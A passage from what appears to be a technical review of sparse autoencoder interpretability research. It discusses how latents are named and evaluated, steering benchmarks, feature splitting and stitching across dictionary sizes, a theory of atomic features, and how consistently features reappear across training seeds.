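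This should be less of a problem for SAE latents, because SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures. But a latent's name still usually comes from one corpus, and a different corpus might have led to a different name. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. That still seems sound, because van der Ben and colleagues found that scores depend a lot on the test texts.

### Latents that stay silent on matching texts

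Reading the texts that activate a latent won't reveal the texts that should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. They collect 15 short excerpts on which the latent fires and ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts of the same kind. If the excerpts all mention watermelons, a new text might be about a woman who craved watermelon during her pregnancy. They measure sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate the latent.

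This test doesn't use the latent's name, and the language model sees only the excerpts when it writes new texts. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave it automatic descriptions of the latent, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

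Ten texts per latent is a small sample, so some of these low values could be due to chance. If all 1,347 latents really fired on 80% of matching texts, and the ten texts were independent, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less. But we would expect only 0.1 latents to score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23 latents that did.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people a latent's excerpts next to one more text, without telling them where that text came from. People judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

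Even a better explainer might not find an accurate name for some latents. Suppose a latent fires on some requests for dangerous information but not on others that people can't distinguish from them. The name "requests for dangerous information" is then too broad, and there may be no narrower phrase that fits. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the general latent's inputs.

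These results don't show how common the problem is in a whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that had enough excerpts and still fired when those excerpts were shortened. This removed rare latents and many that depend on distant context, and they note that the remaining latents may be simpler than average.

### Good scores for SAEs with random parts

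Even when a name fits the inputs, the latent may not match anything in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the experiments that Shi and colleagues cite, with SAEs that had limited freedom to learn. They trained these controls on the same activations as ordinary SAEs, but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values:

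- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The controls scored 0.73 on causal editing, which measures how precisely a researcher can change the model's behavior through the latents, and the trained SAEs scored 0.72. These scores come mainly from SAEs with 73,728 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

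A latent with a random direction could still get a good name. If the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns when each latent should fire, so a latent can fire on a consistent group of texts whatever direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the encoder is frozen, a high threshold picks out activations that lie far along one random direction, and the texts that produced them may have something in common that an explainer can describe.

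The soft-frozen control is less random than it sounds, though. If a latent's direction starts at r, training can move it as far as

0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. Activations in this model have 2,304 entries, and in a space that large a random r is almost perpendicular to any given feature. The latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, which is a fair match. Korznikov and colleagues say that this control in particular matched the trained SAEs on interpretability, so some of its success may come from features it partly learned. The fully frozen controls don't have this freedom.

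A name that correctly describes when a latent fires is useful to someone who wants to find texts about baseball, even if the latent's direction is random. But the name's score is weak evidence that the network has a feature for baseball.

The interpretability figures also come from a single run, and a difference of 0.03 may be smaller than the noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the quality measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The checks were to rescore the same SAE with a different random seed, compare scores with the truth on synthetic SAEs, and test whether the measures distinguished SAEs at different stages of training. Two measures failed more than one check, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers tend to assume, and even the most reliable one was poor at separating variants of the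 same design. Small differences between dictionaries on such measures therefore mean little without repeated runs.

### Scoring a name without reading it

The way researchers build the test texts can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. The texts on which a latent fires are 17-token windows cut around its strongest activation, so the peak falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The marked tokens nearly always include the middle one in these texts, but almost never do in texts on which the latent does not fire.

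Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked, without looking at the name or the words, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced the originals. If the marks in texts where the feature was silent were at random positions instead, this rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the judges would no longer be statistically clear. A rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969 and depends less on this guess.

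The judges may not have used these shortcuts. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer on only 16 items per judge, and the judges rarely followed it on those items. Chen also didn't find that the position of the peak changes which latents get better scores, so names with high scores may still be better than names with low ones. But if a rule can score above 0.838 without using the name, that score alone doesn't show how much the name contributed.

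Older results have a similar weakness. In OpenAI's simulation tests for neurons, the texts with the strongest activations come first in each file. A rule that predicts activity on the first five texts and none on the rest gets a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4 gets 0.160 using the explanations. Chen found this rule only after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

One remedy is to test the judge with wrong names as well. Chen cut windows from ordinary text at random positions, so that the peak could fall anywhere, and ran the simulation test with each latent's own name and then with names shuffled among latents. For 49 latents, a commercial model called Jev got a correlation of 0.331 with their own names and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters got 0.194 and 0.019. The shuffled names serve as a control, as Hewitt and Liang's random tags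 did for probes.

This is good evidence that the names contain information about when latents fire. The amount is modest, since a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in activity. A stronger judge might extract more information from the same names.

### What happens when people rely on the names

The tests so far measure how well a name fits a latent. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) started from the names and tested whether each latent could be used to detect the concept it was named for and to steer the model towards it. They took 500 names from Neuronpedia's lists for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B.

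For detection, a language model wrote texts that contain the concept, and the researchers mixed them with texts that don't. Some of the latter were deliberately difficult and used a related word in a different sense. For "baseball", such a text might be about the bats that live in caves. For steering, the researchers pushed the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is

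3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
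| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Latents chosen by name did poorly on both tasks. The texts in the detection test come from the latent's name, not from the latent itself, so a latent that perfectly detects baseball would do badly if its name were "sport" and most of the texts were about football. Wu and colleagues recognize this and attribute the poor results partly to the names, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

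They tried to correct for it by ignoring the names and using labelled training examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept. Average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the dictionaries' poor detection came from choosing the wrong latent by its name. But counting words did almost as well, at 0.914, so the texts may have been easy to classify, and a latent that responded to a few typical words could have done well on them.

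Steering didn't improve with the new latents (0.157, compared with 0.165). The names don't explain this, because the linear probes, which had no automatic names, were also among the best detectors and nearly the worst at steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may have little effect when added to the activations, as Guo and colleagues' example with two matching entries showed. ReFT-r1 steered much better with a single direction, but its training included the effect on the model's output.

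### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from Gemma Scope SAEs by changing both the names and the choice of latents. They took their names from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They ran posts from eleven of these sites through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag.

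They count a latent as present in a post if it fires on more than a certain share of the tokens, and choose the share that gives the best match. To score the match, they adjust the F1 score so that rare and common tags are comparable. If R is the share of tagged posts in which the latent is present, and F is the share of other posts in which it is present, their score works out as

2R / (1 + R + 999F).

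The number 999 comes from treating every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand, which means false alarms sharply lower a latent's score. A latent present in 60% of baseball posts and 0.1% of others scores about 0.46, while one present in 90% of baseball posts and 1% of others scores 0.15. Jørgensen and Hansen also require at least 50 posts per tag, use a separate measure to remove latents that seem unlikely to affect the output, and keep the best 50 pairs of a latent and a tag.

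With these latents and names, steering on several of the sites' topics worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B and the SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19. In one example, the researchers amplified a latent for alcohol while the model explained how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then added a warning about drinking too much, and the answer scored 1.5 out of 2. When they amplified a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave that answer the top mark for the concept but zero for following the instruction, so the overall score was zero.

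The new procedure differs from AxBench's in several ways, including how it sets the strength of the push. To see whether those differences mattered, Jørgensen and Hansen also used the new procedure to test 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia names. The results were close to AxBench's, so most of the improvement must come from the choice of latents and names.

Some of the improvement seems to come from easier names. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's names, and Jørgensen and Hansen think the model may understand the simpler labels better. But easier names can't be the whole explanation, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting when scored only on whether the concept was present, after being far behind with Neuronpedia's names.

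When Jørgensen and Hansen kept their chosen latents but went back to the Neuronpedia names, steering was still better than with random latents. The fault in AxBench therefore lay partly in the names, many of which were poor, and partly in the latents, which were less likely to steer the model well when picked at random than when picked by this procedure.

The reply doesn't show that most latents could work this well with better names. Fifty pairs from each of eleven sites cover at most 550 latents, or about 0.4% of a dictionary of 131,000. AxBench sampled names at random, so its results are closer to what a typical latent would give, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for good latents. Their procedure also needs labels, so it can't name a latent for a topic that nobody has tagged. It does worse than prompting in overall steering, and it worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B.

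Some of the new names are also imperfect. The formula can give a broad tag to a narrow latent, because a latent can miss many tagged posts and still match the tag if it seldom fires elsewhere. When the researchers amplified a latent they had named "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle. The judge gave zero for the concept, which Jørgensen and Hansen count as a mistake because the topic is closely related to training, but "muscle growth" might have been a better name. Their case is stronger for the latent named "spain", where the judge also gave zero although the model wrote a comment in Spanish.

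### Trying to prove a name wrong

The simplest remedy is to look for texts where the name wrongly predicts whether the latent fires. To test the name "sport", a researcher can write or collect texts about baseball, tennis, football and swimming and run them through the SAE. If only the baseball texts activate the latent, she narrows the name and tests it again. To check whether a name is too narrow, she looks for texts that activate the latent, even weakly, but don't fit the name. Both tests use the SAE to measure the latent's activity directly, so no judge has to guess where it fires.

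A few texts are not enough to confirm a name. If a latent fires on only 80% of the texts that fit its name, it will still fire on all of ten such texts about 11% of the time. With fourteen texts, the chance falls below 5%. A researcher also needs new texts after each revision, since a name revised to fit one set of texts will do well on that set. Revision also has a limit. Tian and colleagues found latents that stay silent on texts indistinguishable from those that activate them. Revising the name of such a latent might produce a long list of exceptions, or a name that only repeats the examples.

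### Finding the intruder

A low score for a name can mean that the explainer chose a poor name or that the latent has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities by testing the latent without a name. They show a reader five excerpts, four that activate the latent with similar strength and one that doesn't activate it at all, and ask which is the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

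They tried this on 56 latents from SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M, serving as the human readers themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. If a reader either sees the pattern or guesses, 65% accuracy means they saw it in about 56% of cases. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the latents agreed closely with the human scores (rank correlation 0.85), so a language model can do the task on a larger scale.

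Paulo and Belrose also used a version of the test to check whether a latent means the same thing when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly. All five excerpts activated the latent, but the intruder activated it at a different strength from the other four. If the latent had one meaning at every strength, the reader could only guess which excerpt was the intruder. When the intruder was among the weakest excerpts and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. When the intruder was a strong excerpt among four weak ones, the model was right only about 13% of the time.

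The strongest excerpts apparently share something that the weak ones lack, and the weak ones have too little in common for a strong one to stand out among them. This is what you would expect if names based on the strongest excerpts are often true only of those excerpts. Readers could still tell weakly activating excerpts from ones that don't activate the feature at all better than chance, so weak activations are not meaningless.

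A latent that does well on the intruder test may still have a bad name, since the test doesn't assess any particular name. The test can also be easier than it looks, because the researchers mark the tokens on which the latent fires but mark random tokens in the intruder. If a latent tends to fire on several neighbouring tokens, the pattern of marks could reveal the intruder.

### Checking what a latent does

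None of these tests measures a latent's effect on the output, which requires an intervention. Liu and Deng set latents to zero and measured the change in the top token's logit. It typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1 for latents with a coherent list of output tokens, depending on the model and layer, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable latents without one. They ran this test on the text that activates each latent most strongly, so a latent could pass it and still behave differently at ordinary levels of activity.

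Steering tests a name more fully because the judge can look at whole answers. But it also harms the answers, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call it a form of controlled damage.

The best-supported names pass a test on inputs and a separate test on outputs. The names of Jørgensen and Hansen's latents come close to this. When the researchers stopped screening latents for their likely effect, and chose latents and names only by the posts in which the latents fire, steering got only slightly worse. So for those few hundred latents, a name based on the inputs usually described the effect as well.

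## What a larger dictionary contains that a smaller one does not

A name applies to one latent in one dictionary. If a researcher trains a second dictionary with twice as many latents on the same activations, some of the old latents reappear almost unchanged, others are replaced by several narrower ones, and some of the new latents have no counterpart in the first dictionary.

A larger dictionary can split one latent from a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 text in a small dictionary, and three in its place in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. They called this feature splitting. Other latents in a larger dictionary seem to cover something the smaller one left out. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that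 a smaller one lacked.

Whether a larger dictionary adds information or only detail matters for whether features are canonical units, which Leask and colleagues define as complete, indivisible and unique. If it adds information, the smaller dictionary was incomplete. If it only adds detail, its features may be closer to indivisible units, or the training loss may simply favor dividing the same information more finely.

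### When one latent becomes several

Bussmann and Leask describe a clear case of splitting in the discussion below their post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which compares dictionaries for GPT-2 small. A dictionary with 768 latents has one latent for weekdays. A dictionary with 49,152 has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and their average direction is close to that of the single weekday latent. But language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which takes only two directions to describe, not seven. The finer latents are easy to name, but they may be no closer to the network's own units.

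Splitting can occur even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case from Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss on these data than the best dictionary of two latents, for every sparsity weight up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a yes-or-no property about position in a sentence spread over at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small group of prompts with no recognizable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents play different roles in the network.

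### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to test whether they add new information or only finer detail, a method they call stitching. It works because a reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent, so a researcher can add a term from another dictionary. The added latent keeps its own encoder weights, so it fires on the same inputs as before. The constants in the two decoders differ, but in practice only slightly.

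If adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary was already reconstructing that part of the activation, and the added latent duplicates it. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues first sort them by direction. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call the latent novel if the similarity is below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it is above.

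For example, dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small both have a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a similarity of 0.99. The larger dictionary also has a latent for "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary is a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. The smaller dictionary does especially badly on inputs that activate the "make sure" latent it lacks. Its error on them is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

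Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary, one at a time:

| Latents from the larger dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The threshold predicted the direction of the change for 80% of the latents. Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries. Some of this gain may come from having more latents active on each input, which usually lowers the error. The "make sure" comparison doesn't have this problem, and Bussmann and Leask found the same pattern on average across all 657, so the evidence that the small dictionary is incomplete seems solid.

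The similarity threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case shows why it works. Suppose x = a·d, where d is the new latent's direction, and let s be the cosine similarity between d and the nearest direction e in the smaller dictionary. With e alone, the best reconstruction is a·s·e, and the squared error is a²(1 − s²). If the new latent is added with activity a, it reconstructs x by itself, so e's contribution is surplus and the squared error becomes a²s². Adding the latent therefore helps only if s² is less than 1 − s², which means s must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

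The rule can fail when a new latent combines several old ones. Suppose d combines three perpendicular directions from the small dictionary in equal parts. Its similarity to each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the rule classes it as novel, even though the small dictionary can rebuild it exactly. Only the change in error would reveal the mistake. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4, perhaps because such cases were more common there. The similarities also vary continuously, with a cluster at the top and a long tail below it, so the number of "novel" latents depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

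Leask and colleagues complete the move to the larger dictionary by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others. They link every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds the threshold and swap each linked group as a whole. For instance, they would replace a single weekday latent with all its counterparts in the larger dictionary at once. Most swaps slightly increase the error when done alone, but nearly all lower L0. Many latents in a larger dictionary thus serve mainly to represent what the smaller one already captures, but with fewer active latents.

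The error keeps falling as dictionaries grow, though by less with each doubling:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Fall from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

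If so much of a large dictionary repeats what smaller ones contain, a dictionary made only of novel latents should have a lower error for its size. Bussmann and Leask built one by starting with the smallest dictionary, adding the novel latents from each larger one in turn, and retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, it had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But the comparison isn't fair, because these stitched dictionaries use many more latents per input. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Relaxing the sparsity penalty would lower an ordinary dictionary's error too, and Bussmann and Leask say they aren't sure how to interpret the result.

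### Compound latents

Stitching also revealed latents in the larger dictionary that each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Splitting can't explain these, because a latent produced by splitting has only one predecessor. They look more like the nine combined latents, such as "blue square", in the earlier example of colored shapes.

The sparsity penalty favors these combined latents over the six simple latents for color and shape, just as it favored the third latent in the two-dimensional example. If k properties have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1, a combined latent reduces the total activity from k to √k, so the reduction grows with the number of properties.

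Combined latents take up more of the dictionary. Representing 100 colors and 100 shapes separately takes 200 latents, while representing every combination takes 10,000. But the loss doesn't penalize dictionary size, which the researcher fixes in advance. A small dictionary has no room for most combinations, but a large one can include the common ones, so enlarging the dictionary may not be enough to produce indivisible units.

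To look for compounds, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE. They took the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries and treated them as if they were activations. The second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, rewrites each direction as

d ≈ g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + …,

plus a constant, where the m's come from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents" and about four of the g's are nonzero on average. In their best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

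These breakdowns are informative about the latents. GPT-4o-mini used the names of a latent's active meta-latents to pick its description from five options, and was right for 73% of 1,000 latents. Guessing would have given 20%, but the four wrong options described random latents and so were probably easy to rule out. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The large dictionary's latents can therefore be partly described as sums of latents from a small one.

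It is less clear how large that part is. The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. This is far more than chance, since four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain less than 10% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The unexplained variance, almost half, could be error in the meta-SAE. It could also be a part of the "Einstein" direction that no combination of the meta-latents for scientists, Germany and fame can reproduce, in which case the latent would combine several shared parts with one of its own.

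Shi and colleagues raise a more basic problem: a meta-SAE reconstructs weights and does not test activity or behavior. Two latents may share part of their direction because they make some of the same words more likely, as Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about clusters of features would predict. "Einstein" and "physicist" would then share a component even if the network treated each as a single unit. One could test the breakdown by removing the "Germany" component from the Einstein direction, adding the rest to the model's activations, and checking whether the model still produces facts about Einstein but loses his country of birth. Without such a test, the breakdown shows that the directions share components, but not that the network uses those components separately.

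### A theory of atomic features

Realists can reply that the compounds come from bad settings. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this reply into a mathematical theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that networks have features of their own and work out what follows.

They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of the directions of atomic features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. There are M features, and at most K are active on any input. They also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to canceling out. Two inputs with K active features each can differ in up to 2K features, so this requirement ensures that two different sets of strengths can't produce the same activation.

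The first theorem compares this dictionary with any other that rebuilds every activation exactly. No such alternative can work with fewer than K active latents per input. An alternative with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K active latents on some inputs, and one with the same M and K can differ only in the order of its latents. The atoms would then be close to canonical units. However, the theorem doesn't exclude dictionaries with more than M latents, so a researcher can't use it to determine that a dictionary is too large.

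The nine combined latents can describe each picture exactly with one active latent instead of two only if features such as blue and square always occur in the same proportion. The theorem assumes that the proportions vary, so the combined latents don't contradict it. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 2, the closest a "blue square" latent can get is 1.5 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Training may still produce such a latent, because an SAE's loss trades accuracy for sparsity. With an L1 penalty, the combined latent gives a lower loss than the two simple ones once λ exceeds about 0.71. Whether training produces compounds therefore depends on how much the proportions vary and how strong the penalty is.

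The second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. If training comes close to the lowest possible error, with K set correctly, such a dictionary recovers the most common atoms instead of learning mixtures of them. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk with tree" would be handy, but to describe a tree alone, the person would need a second word to take the sidewalk away. Separate words are more useful as long as each thing sometimes appears without the other.

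The guarantee is weak because it covers only atoms that are more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms beyond the dictionary's capacity combined. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the square root of dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles it. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

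Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. The theory predicts that many latents from a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, about 70% of the directions had a match of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes, and more common latents were more likely to persist. Matching latents by activity instead of direction gave a share of 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

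It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms common in both. Across pairs of text collections, between 26% and 59% of latents matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched. Similarity between the texts therefore doesn't seem to explain the overlap on its own.

One surprising prediction is that a broad latent lost to splitting should return in a still larger dictionary. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one latent, the best choice is a blend, which Peng and colleagues call a molecule, that fires on all pets. With room for two, the best choice is the molecules "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on every pet. With room for three, the dictionary can hold each atom separately, so the "pet" latent again fires on all pets.

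The latents for inputs that begin with the letter a change as the dictionary grows. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs in each of four groups, which began with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent still fired on every "ah" input but on only 24% to 39% of the inputs in each of the other three groups, which now had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, one latent again fired on at least 93% of the inputs in each group, and each group also had its own latent.

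Dictionary size may not be the cause of the dip in the middle, though. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per input in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they gave the small dictionaries as many active latents as the large ones, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This supports their explanation of compounds but weakens the claim that increasing dictionary size brings broad latents back.

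The analysis of molecules is also partly circular. It treats the latents of the largest dictionary as atoms, so they count as indivisible by definition. The latents for two-letter beginnings give better evidence, because they overlapped less in the largest dictionary. If they all contained a common "starts with a" component, their directions should be similar. Their median similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in the largest, although the largest also allowed twice as many active latents.

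On this theory, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Peng and colleagues interpret these as molecules that share a San Francisco component. A weaker sparsity penalty should move their directions apart. Nobody seems to have tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, and tests of the theory so far cover embeddings of whole texts, not the activations inside a language model. Training a meta-SAE on a large dictionary with a looser sparsity setting would be a fairly direct test of the dispute with Leask and colleagues.

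### Training the same dictionary twice

If there is only one correct set of units, two SAEs of the same size should both find it. Researchers test this by changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. As a check on stitching, Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match of at least 0.7 in the other. Shi and colleagues describe these dictionaries as having 3,072 latents each and different seeds.

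Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much lower agreement. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for encoder weights and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In a pair for Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in a pair for Llama 3 8B.

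In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries and found that a latent in one had a match in about 75% of the others, on average.

| Study | Model and place | Dictionary size | What must match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 3,072 | decoder direction | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder direction | about 75% |
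| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to any one factor, but Paulo and Belrose varied several factors separately. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents fired on each input, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, agreement was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. The 94% figure comes from small dictionaries with an L1 penalty, so it should be near the top of the range.

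Requiring a one-to-one pairing makes little difference, but a test that compares encoder weights can be stricter than one that compares only decoder directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, when a third latent is added to the dictionary, the second latent keeps its decoder direction of (0, 1), but its encoder weights become (−4/3, 1). If those weights were (0, 1) before, their similarity to the new ones is only 0.6. The latent would pass a test on its decoder direction but fail Paulo and Belrose's test, which seems right because it now fires on different inputs.

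The threshold of 0.7 is less of a problem here than in stitching. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups, one with high similarity and one with low, so moving the threshold slightly wouldn't change the results much. Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, fires on fragments of longer words. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but a researcher who trains one dictionary will still miss some interpretable latents. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

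Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less with each other, the opposite of what realists expected. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a universal list of the model's features. Realists could attribute some of the disagreement to rarity, since larger dictionaries contain rarer latents, which have fewer examples to learn from. A latent that fires on one token in a million has about 8,000 examples in 8 billion tokens. But rarity can't explain all of the disagreement, because many of the unshared latents fired more often than latents shared by all nine dictionaries.

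### Stable spaces with unstable directions

An average can hide large differences between latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many latents in their dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

Explanations of unstable latents mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose explanations more often mention phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents, using sets of unstable latents four times as large to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next token.

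When an unstable latent fails to reappear, the information may still be there in another form. Take three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second dictionary with

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

Both sets consist of perpendicular directions of length 1 and span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches.

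Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of something similar in GPT-2. The unstable directions from one run occupied much the same space as those from another. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary did almost as well on a dictionary from a different seed. In artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered the right space but found different directions within it each time. This suggests that some of the disagreement between seeds comes from dividing the same space into different directions.

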